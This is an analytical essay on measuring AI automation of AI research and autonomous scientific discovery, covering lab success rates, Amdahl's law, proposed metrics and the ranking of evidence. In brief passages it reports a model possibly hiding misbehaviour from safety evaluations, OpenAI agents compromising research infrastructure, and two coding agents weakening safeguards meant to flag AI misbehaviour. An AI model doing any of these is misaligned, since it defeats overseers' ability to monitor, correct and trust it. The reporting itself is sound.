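Safety research, too, often lacks an easy way to check results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may hide its misbehaviour, so a better safety score could mean either that the model is safer or that it hides misbehaviour better.

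AI can sometimes also help researchers decide which ideas to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), sometimes more accurately than human experts. The experimenters could check these predictions against known results, but no such results exist for ideas that nobody has tried.

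AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether AI must overcome it to improve itself. The essay also says that people often recognise bottlenecks late, which is a reason for caution about any list of them, including the table above. For example, few people saw how much energy infrastructure would matter before companies began spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

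### The research intern

OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a step towards the automated researcher it wants by 2028. It uses "intern" to mean a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

Under the definition, people still specify the task and direct the work, which is often the difficult part. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that managed one three-day task in ten could arguably qualify. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this does not refute the claim, but an AI intern that needs this much help is still far from a researcher who works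 alone.

OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also called at the time for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. The announcement was therefore more than an advertisement, though the company still benefits from appearing to be ahead.

The most quoted figure in the September report was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a night spent trying to fix the same bug adds to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Each researcher also ran more experiments than before, but had far more computing power.

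Agents seem to have replaced some of the work that OpenAI's researchers used to do for each other. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Nobody set out to improve these numbers, which makes them more convincing as evidence.

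### 46 per cent of which tasks?

OpenAI published its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The table shows its estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. "Serving" a model means running the finished model for users.

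| Kind of task | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The tasks were jobs that OpenAI's researchers had chosen to hand to agents in the course of their work. This makes the figures more realistic than a benchmark's, but it also means that the 46 per cent is not a share of all AI research. If a researcher has ten tasks, gives four to agents and gets two back finished, the success rate is 50 per cent, although agents have done only a fifth of the tasks.

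The success rate can also change because researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. If an agent completes 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, a researcher who delegates equal numbers of each will see a success rate of 50 per cent. If she learns what the agent does well and makes four fifths of her requests easy ones, the rate rises to 68 per cent. The rate can also fall if people give better agents harder work. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the doubling since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Running each new model on a fixed set of old tasks would separate the two effects.

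OpenAI also did the grading. For the September report, an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are probably tasks whose results are hard to check, so the September success rates are least informative about the research agents are most likely to struggle with. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison of March with October, so readers cannot simply add the November figures to the September graphs. Researchers outside the company could help by grading a random sample of the same tasks.

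The gap between 79 and 25 per cent is hard to explain. Code for serving models should be fairly easy to check, since tests can show whether it returns the right answers quickly enough, but easy checking evidently isn't sufficient. The code also has to fit into a large existing system, and the tasks in that group may have been longer. The figure for monitoring is surprisingly high, because Chan and colleagues had written in March that monitoring could be particularly tricky for large runs, and that there was little data on how well AI could help. However, noticing a fault is only part of the job, and people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

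OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. If a team of ten would rather lose four people than its agents, its members must think that six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without them:

10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7

So the median researcher apparently thinks agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive, assuming that a team's output is proportional to its size. The question was hypothetical, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Still, 1.7 is much lower than you would expect from the agents' running time.

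### Why the slowest part matters most

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, and the rest stays the same:

80 ÷ 10 + 20 = 28 days

100 ÷ 28 ≈ 3.6

The whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, and the table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| What AI does | Days needed | Speed-up |
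|---|---|---|
| Makes 80% of the work ten times faster | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Does 80% of the work instantly | 20 | 5 times |
| Makes 80% ten times faster, but people need 12 days to check it | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Makes 95% ten times faster | 14.5 | 6.9 times |
| Makes all of it ten times faster | 10 | 10 times |

Speeding up the first 80 per cent of a project's work tenfold makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and speeding up the last 20 per cent tenfold as well makes it 10 times as fast. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, says that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both groups could accept all of OpenAI's figures and still disagree about whether AI will automate the last 20 per cent.

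Checking the work of AI systems takes time. *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, published by The Decoder, describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. The agents' conduct also has to be checked. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, a delay that a success rate for individual tasks would not include. In October, it reported that two coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

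The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that a faster team does the same work as before. A team that can test an idea in an hour might try twenty ideas instead of spending a week debating which is best, which would save some of the slow 20 per cent. But twenty experiments need more computing power than one, and OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

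### Do Google DeepMind's two statements conflict?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, though some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above that trend. Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

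The Google and OpenAI figures are not comparable enough to show which company has automated more. One counts code changes and the other research tasks, and "steer" could cover anything from one short comment to an afternoon of corrections. Subtracting 88 from 100 therefore does not establish that Google's agents worked alone 12 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent at OpenAI.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of recent models and the speed of their release. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop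 future models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

Most of this is compatible with the October report. AI can contribute a lot to research without speeding up progress if progress is also getting harder. If each year's improvement takes twice as much work as the last, a laboratory whose staff become twice as productive thanks to AI will improve at the same rate as before, and would improve more slowly without it. Frequent releases don't prove that research is accelerating either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth rather than successive generations.

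The explanations of the recent gains are harder to reconcile. In October the company attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and investment, but in November its chief gave AI much of the credit for the Gemini 4 models. AI's contribution may have grown in those six weeks, especially for the later models, but the incentives had also changed. Google's safety framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, which gave the company a reason not to find an acceleration in October. Its chief had more reason to emphasise one in November, in a newspaper interview after a run of successful releases.

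The October report is the better guide to overall speed, because it uses an index that the company had tracked over time. If Google published the same index up to the end of November, along with the growth in computing power, outsiders could see whether anything had changed. Even a clear rise would need careful interpretation, because a new kind of model can speed up progress whether people or AI systems invent it. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated, but the change seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

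### What to measure besides benchmarks

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human score for comparison or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. The benchmarks' problems are also often unlike those at the leading laboratories. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, added in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

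Better benchmarks would not solve the whole problem. As Chan and colleagues point out, a benchmark tests what an agent can do alone on a tidy task, most often in software engineering. It cannot show whether a company has handed such work over to agents, how long people spend checking the results, or whether research has sped up. In March 2026 they therefore proposed 14 metrics, most of which record what happens inside a company. The table shows five of them.

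| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less time writing code, more time directing and reviewing AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | A smaller staff doing the same research | Funding, or the job market |
| Where computing power goes | A larger share for agents used inside the company | Changes in demand from customers |
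| Capital share of research spending | A rising share for computing | Bigger training runs, or dearer chips |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI recommendations that people adopt with little change | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |

The number of researchers could be a misleading measure of how much AI research is automated in the early stages. While people still do the part that limits the pace of the rest, their work becomes more valuable, and a company might hire more of them.

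The capital share is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If a laboratory spends $500 million on computing, $400 million on staff and $100 million on other things, its capital share is 50 per cent. If it then replaces half its staff with agents that cost the same as the staff they replace, its spending on computing rises to $700 million and its capital share to 70 per cent. But a laboratory that kept all its staff and spent another $667 million on training a larger model would also reach 70 per cent. The third metric in the table can distinguish the two cases, because the extra computing power goes to agents in the first laboratory and to training in the second. This is why Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together.

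Chan and colleagues want to know what people do all day, such as whether a safety researcher is designing an experiment or checking an agent's code. OpenAI's November report partly addresses this with a tally of contributions by research area, in which work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. The tally covers the subjects people work on, but not their daily tasks.

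Companies would collect most of these numbers themselves, and they might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could check the results or run the staff surveys. They also acknowledge that many of the metrics would lag, since they measure automation that has already happened, and that they might barely change when the last step is automated. In a company where agents did everything except choose the direction of research, researchers would already spend little time on code and most of the money would already go to computing. If agents then took over that choice too, progress could speed up dramatically while those two numbers hardly changed. The survey of high-stakes decisions would be more likely to detect the change, but it is among the harder metrics to collect, and companies have strong reasons to keep the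 answers secret.

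## Which signs would show that AI does science on its own?

Chan and colleagues' metrics would record what happens inside AI companies, but the companies can keep the results secret. Outsiders mostly have to judge from public signs: a benchmark score, an accepted paper, a count of discoveries, a famous problem solved or a company announcement. Each of these is more likely if AI does science on its own, but it is weak evidence if it would be about as likely with people still doing an essential part of the work.

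An AI system could reasonably be said to do science on its own if it reaches level 4 on King's scale of autonomy, where a system forms its own questions within a broad field, and produces results that experts consider important. King adds that a system should be able to repeat the achievement on other problems, not just give one striking demonstration.

### How much a sign should change your mind

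If 20 of 100 AI systems do science on their own and the other 80 need people for an essential part of the work, a system picked at random has a 20 per cent probability of being autonomous. The table uses invented numbers to compare two signs of autonomy.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems that show it | 90% of 20 = 18 | 70% of 20 = 14 |
| Other systems that show it | 60% of 80 = 48 | 5% of 80 = 4 |
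| Probability of autonomy if you see it | 18 ÷ 66 = 27% | 14 ÷ 18 = 78% |
| Probability of autonomy if you don't | 2 ÷ 34 = 6% | 6 ÷ 82 = 7% |

The rare sign is stronger evidence than the common one. Seeing it raises the probability that a system is autonomous from 20 to 78 per cent, even though almost a third of autonomous systems don't show it. Almost every autonomous system shows the common sign, but so do most other systems, so seeing it raises the probability only to 27 per cent.

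The strength of a sign as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.5 for the common sign (90 ÷ 60) and 14 for the rare one (70 ÷ 5). It would take seven independent common signs to provide as much evidence as one rare sign. In practice, common signs are seldom independent. For example, a benchmark score, the company's post about the score and ten news articles about the post should count as one sign.

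The absence of a common sign is more useful evidence than its presence. For example, a system that can't do well on a benchmark in its field is probably not doing science there on its own.

### The usual signs

| Sign | How it has appeared while people did an essential part | How often it would appear without autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | AI models won Olympiad gold on problems that people had set | Very often |
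| Accepted paper | People chose the ideas and the best papers before The AI Scientist's workshop success | Often |
| Large count of discoveries | AM made about 200, nearly all of them already familiar | Very often |
| Famous problem solved | Alpöge steered Claude towards the Riemann proof | Fairly often |
| Company announcement | OpenAI staff announced ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 had found in old papers | Very often |

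A benchmark consists of tasks that people have chosen and know how to mark, so even a perfect score is compatible with level 1. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, a university team's system built on public models, had solved nine of ten unpublished research problems with no human input. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. These results are excellent evidence that AI can find proofs. But mathematicians had chosen all ten problems and knew that each had a proof of at most 12 pages, which nobody knows about an open problem.

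An accepted paper is weak evidence that AI does science on its own when a system can produce many papers quickly. According to *AI Finds A Way*, The AI Scientist wrote hundreds of papers in a week. If reviewers wrongly accept 5 per cent of worthless papers, a system that submits 200 of them would get about ten accepted.

Counting results has a similar weakness, even when most of them are correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems in its October release. That is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of the 4,000 it had tried. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained useful hints.

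Solving a famous problem is the best of the five signs, because the problem's importance was settled before any machine solved it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results such as the unit-distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics. The term fits because an existence proof shows that something can happen without showing how often it happens or how much help it takes.

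Company announcements are the weakest sign, because a company has a reason to announce a new result whether or not the model worked alone, and the company chooses the wording.

### Stronger signs and how to measure them

A better sign rules out other explanations. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), by Terence Tao, lists the explanations that most of the evidence doesn't rule out. People announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much mathematicians helped, or how close the answer was to published work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

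Their own benchmark addresses most of these complaints. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit, no internet and no human guidance. Lean checked the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

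Three of the stronger signs are that the tester fixed the problems and instructions in advance, reported every attempt, and was not the company that built the model. A company could do the first two itself by depositing its list of problems and its exact prompts with a third party before it starts. The success rate would then be calculated over every problem on the list, and nobody could shorten the list afterwards. For tests run by outsiders, the best check is whether other people could repeat them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) makes this possible by linking to the code, logs and referee reports.

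The low scores soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release that month. It keeps these separate from solutions found under the benchmark's rules. The difference between two and 17 could come from a better unreleased model, bigger budgets or human help. Running OpenAI's model under the original rules would show how much of the difference came from the model.

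#### Earlier work and human help

Before anyone announces an AI discovery, someone should search for earlier work and test how reliable that search is. Even careful reviewers miss things. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, dropped one problem after a second review found the answer already in the literature. Researchers can test a search by mixing in disguised known results and counting how many it catches. If it catches only 70 of 100, finding no earlier work is weak evidence that a result is new. The models can't yet be trusted to search alone, since First Proof's referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

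A log of human help needs to record what people did as well as how many hours they spent. King points out that replacing a bottle of reagent is not equivalent to supplying the decisive idea. Suppose a technician spends 40 hours loading plates for one robot, while an expert spends ten minutes telling another system which theorem to use. Counting only hours would make the second system look far more autonomous, when it is probably less so. The best way to find out how much a suggestion mattered is to rerun the system several times without it and see how often it still succeeds.

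#### What happens a year later

Results that still stand after a year, and that other people have built on, are much less likely to be wrong or trivial. The measure should count only independent uses. One of the most important papers in OpenAI's release proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the same release cited it. They also noted that the release's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem depended on two other new results from the release, which nobody had yet confirmed. If either is wrong, the papers built on it may fail too, so citations within a release are not independent support.

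The same paper also shows that this measure can be unfair. The full Riemann hypothesis, proved the following month, is a stronger theorem, so mathematicians may soon have no reason to cite the weaker one. Someone counting citations in October 2027 might wrongly conclude that the weaker theorem had never mattered.

#### Choosing the problem

So far, people have chosen almost all the important problems that AI has solved. A system that chose important problems well by itself would therefore be a sign of autonomy. One of Barkeshli and colleagues' ten criteria for an autonomous mathematician is that it should select a few of its proposals as especially interesting, and that there should be independent evidence that it selected well.

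To get that evidence, organisers could ask a system for ten questions in some field, ask leading researchers for ten more, and publish all twenty without saying who proposed which. After two years, they would count how many from each set other scientists had chosen to work on. The test would be slow, but hard to pass just by writing persuasively, because scientists would have to spend their own time on the questions.

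There is some reason to expect current systems to do badly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that they are prone to the McNamara fallacy of attending to what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest. A system with this fault would choose questions because their answers are easy to score.

#### Success without a cheap check

A system can succeed in mathematics even if it is wrong very often. Suppose it is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a free, perfect checker rejects the failures. After 10,000 attempts it will have about ten correct proofs, enough for an impressive announcement. If each check were a clinical trial costing $1 million, each success would cost about $1 billion. To succeed there, the system would have to identify its good ideas before testing them.

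Success with slow or expensive checks is therefore a stronger sign of scientific judgement. Researchers can measure it by having the system register a few predictions before the experiments start, then reporting how all of them turned out. Cao and Yang distinguish this from a harder case, in which nobody yet has a standard for judging the idea. The value of a concept such as entropy became clear only through the theories and technologies that people later built with it. No test can measure that value in advance, so the only good measure for new concepts is whether other scientists come to use them.

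### What a provenance record would hold

Most of these measures depend on knowing what happened during the research. King proposes that every scientific claim should carry a provenance record, a file that a computer can read and that traces the claim back to its origins. It would hold:

- the question and who chose it
- the hypothesis, and how probable the system thought it was before and after the tests
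- the papers, data and simulations that the system used
- the experiments it selected, its reasons, and the alternatives it rejected
- the raw observations and every step of the analysis
- the version of each model, the important prompts, and the changes that people made
- which contributions came from people and which from machines
- the uncertainty that remains

With a record like this for the Riemann proof, outsiders could look up who first suggested the long chain of theta lifts. At present they can only rely on Alpöge's account. A computer could also search thousands of such records for every result whose hypothesis came from a person, which would be hopeless with thousands of papers.

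King wants the record to show what happened as well as what was planned. A log entry for a robot dispensing 100 microlitres of liquid is weaker evidence than a reading from a balance, since the nozzle may have been blocked. King also thinks the amount of detail should depend on how much the machine contributed, so a spelling correction would not need a report.

The idea is practical, at least for narrow systems. Ding and colleagues note that King's robot scientists already logged their hypotheses and the origins of their results in this way. But Adam considered only one kind of hypothesis, and an agent that can read anything and write its own programs would be harder to log. Companies may also object to publishing prompts and failed attempts that would help their competitors. Giving independent inspectors a confidential copy would mostly resolve that objection. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress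 in mathematics* explains that the company took advice on its October release from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Such a group could inspect the logs.

#### What the record would miss

The most serious gap in the record is human work that a model absorbed in training, before the record began. For example, a complete log of the uncredited copying in First Proof's second round might show labels from an earlier paper appearing with no visible source. Similarly, a log of Claude's discovery of ART might show no trace of Mestre's unpublished analyses, even if they had somehow influenced it.

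*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover is asked to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Sarnak calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the program that learned chess from the rules without studying human games. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a great deal of other people's theory, so a system that settled the conjecture from scratch could not have borrowed the argument. Failure would mean much less than success, because human mathematicians don't work from scratch either.

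A less extreme test is to train a model only on material from before a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. King considers this a stronger test than ordinary rediscovery but warns that later knowledge can still leak in indirectly. For example, the people who design the test know which questions turned out to have answers.

A record also can't include a colleague's suggestion over lunch about what to type next. And a model's explanation of its choices may be a plausible story made up afterwards, as King acknowledges. Records make human help much easier to detect, but outside runs are still better evidence that there was none.

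### Do critics keep raising the bar?

Supporters of AI often complain, with some justification, that whatever a machine achieves, critics decide afterwards that it was not real discovery. When a computer solved the Robbins problem, critics could say that people had posed it, and when AI solved more Erdős problems, they could say that the problems were obscure. If no result could persuade a critic, the critic's opinion is not based on evidence.

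But people can also have good reasons to change a standard. Before AlphaEvolve and its successors, it was reasonable to think that anything able to solve an open problem must understand mathematics broadly. Some open problems then turned out to be easy and neglected, so it made sense to stop treating a solution as proof of broad understanding.

The criteria should be fixed before the results come in. Adamczewski and Bloom do this, and Bloom is well placed to because he had criticised others for treating Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress. He committed in advance to 68 problems and wrote that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Now that 17 have solutions, he can't dismiss them as minor without contradicting himself. In the second round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues similarly asked the mathematicians who supplied problems to describe beforehand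 how new and difficult each proof was.

Fixed criteria can also fail because a system may meet them in a way nobody foresaw. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. A critic who finds that this has happened should say so and write a better criterion for the next round, but still count the result under the old one. It would also help if critics stated in advance how much each result would change their minds. Someone who writes "if this happens, I will go from 20 to 60 per cent" will find it much harder to change the standard later.

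### Do the strict signs come too late?

A second objection is that by the time AI has passed all these tests, it will be too late to prepare. A government that waited to see whether results held up for a year, and whether experts had begun working on questions a machine had raised, might be two or three years behind events. In mathematics, much happened in the seven months between the unit-distance proof and the end of 2026.

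This is a reason not to wait for certainty, but not a reason to treat weak signs as strong ones. How sure you need to be depends on what you plan to do. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if AI does science on its own. It is worth taking at any probability above 10 per cent, so 27 per cent is enough, and so was the original 20. If the precaution costs $50 million, the probability has to be above 50 per cent, and it makes sense to look for a stronger sign first.

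In the meantime, each late sign can have an earlier substitute.

| Late sign | Earlier and weaker sign | What the earlier sign can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results stand a year later | Few serious corrections in the first month | Errors that take experts a long time to find |
| Other scientists build on the results | Scientists who study a result can solve problems that they couldn't solve before | Whether they would choose to use it |
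| Experts take up the system's questions | Experts rate the questions highly without knowing where they came from | Whether anyone would spend a year on them |
| Success where checking is slow | Accurate predictions about experiments that will finish within weeks | Skill at designing a long research project |
| Outsiders run the system | The company releases logs for a random sample of attempts | Help that nobody logged |

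The first substitute is already available for OpenAI's October release. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. King borrows the second substitute from Donald Michie. It needs only two groups of scientists, one that studies the machine's explanation and one that works from the data alone.

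An early sign is trustworthy if it has predicted the later sign in the past. Suppose that after two years, scientists have taken up 40 per cent of the questions that experts rated highly and 5 per cent of the rest. A high rating would then be a useful early sign, because highly rated questions were eight times as likely to be taken up. If the figures were 20 and 15 per cent instead, forecasters should stop using the ratings.

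### Ranking the signs

The table ranks the signs by how rarely they would appear if people were still doing an essential part of the work. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these rates.

| Rank | Sign | When it comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts take up problems that the system chose | After one to three years |
| 2 | Success where no cheap verifier exists | After months or years |
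| 3 | Outsiders run the system without helping it | Weeks after they get access |
| 4 | A full log shows little human help | With the announcement |
| 5 | Problems and prompts fixed in advance | With the results |
| 6 | Results stand and others build on them | After a year or more |
| 7 | All attempts reported | With the results |
| 8 | A good search finds no earlier work | Before the announcement |
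| 9 | A famous problem solved | On the day |
| 10 | Accepted paper | After a few months |
| 11 | High benchmark score | Within days of a model's release |
| 12 | Large count of discoveries | On the day |
| 13 | Company announcement | First of all |

The sixth sign ranks low because lasting results are strong evidence of quality but weak evidence of autonomy. The Robbins proof has stood for 30 years, and biologists use AlphaFold's predictions every day, but the programs behind them could each do only a narrow task that people had set. The seventh and eighth signs have the same limitation, because people can report every attempt and search the literature properly while doing much of the research themselves. Both are still worth having, because without them a highly autonomous machine might be producing only lucky or well-known results.

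The signs are also stronger evidence together. An expert might take up a machine's question that a person had picked from a list of 500, so judging the first sign requires the log from the fourth. When there is no easy way to check results, a success could be one lucky guess in a hundred, so judging it requires the full list of attempts.

Reliable signs tend to come late, but the third sign, outside runs, is the exception. These runs can start within weeks of a model's release, and they rule out most kinds of hidden help. Their main weakness so far is that people have supplied the problems. First Proof, which plans its next round for January 2027, could begin to fix this with little extra work by asking each system to propose three problems of its own. Referees would rate these alongside three from mathematicians without knowing which were which.
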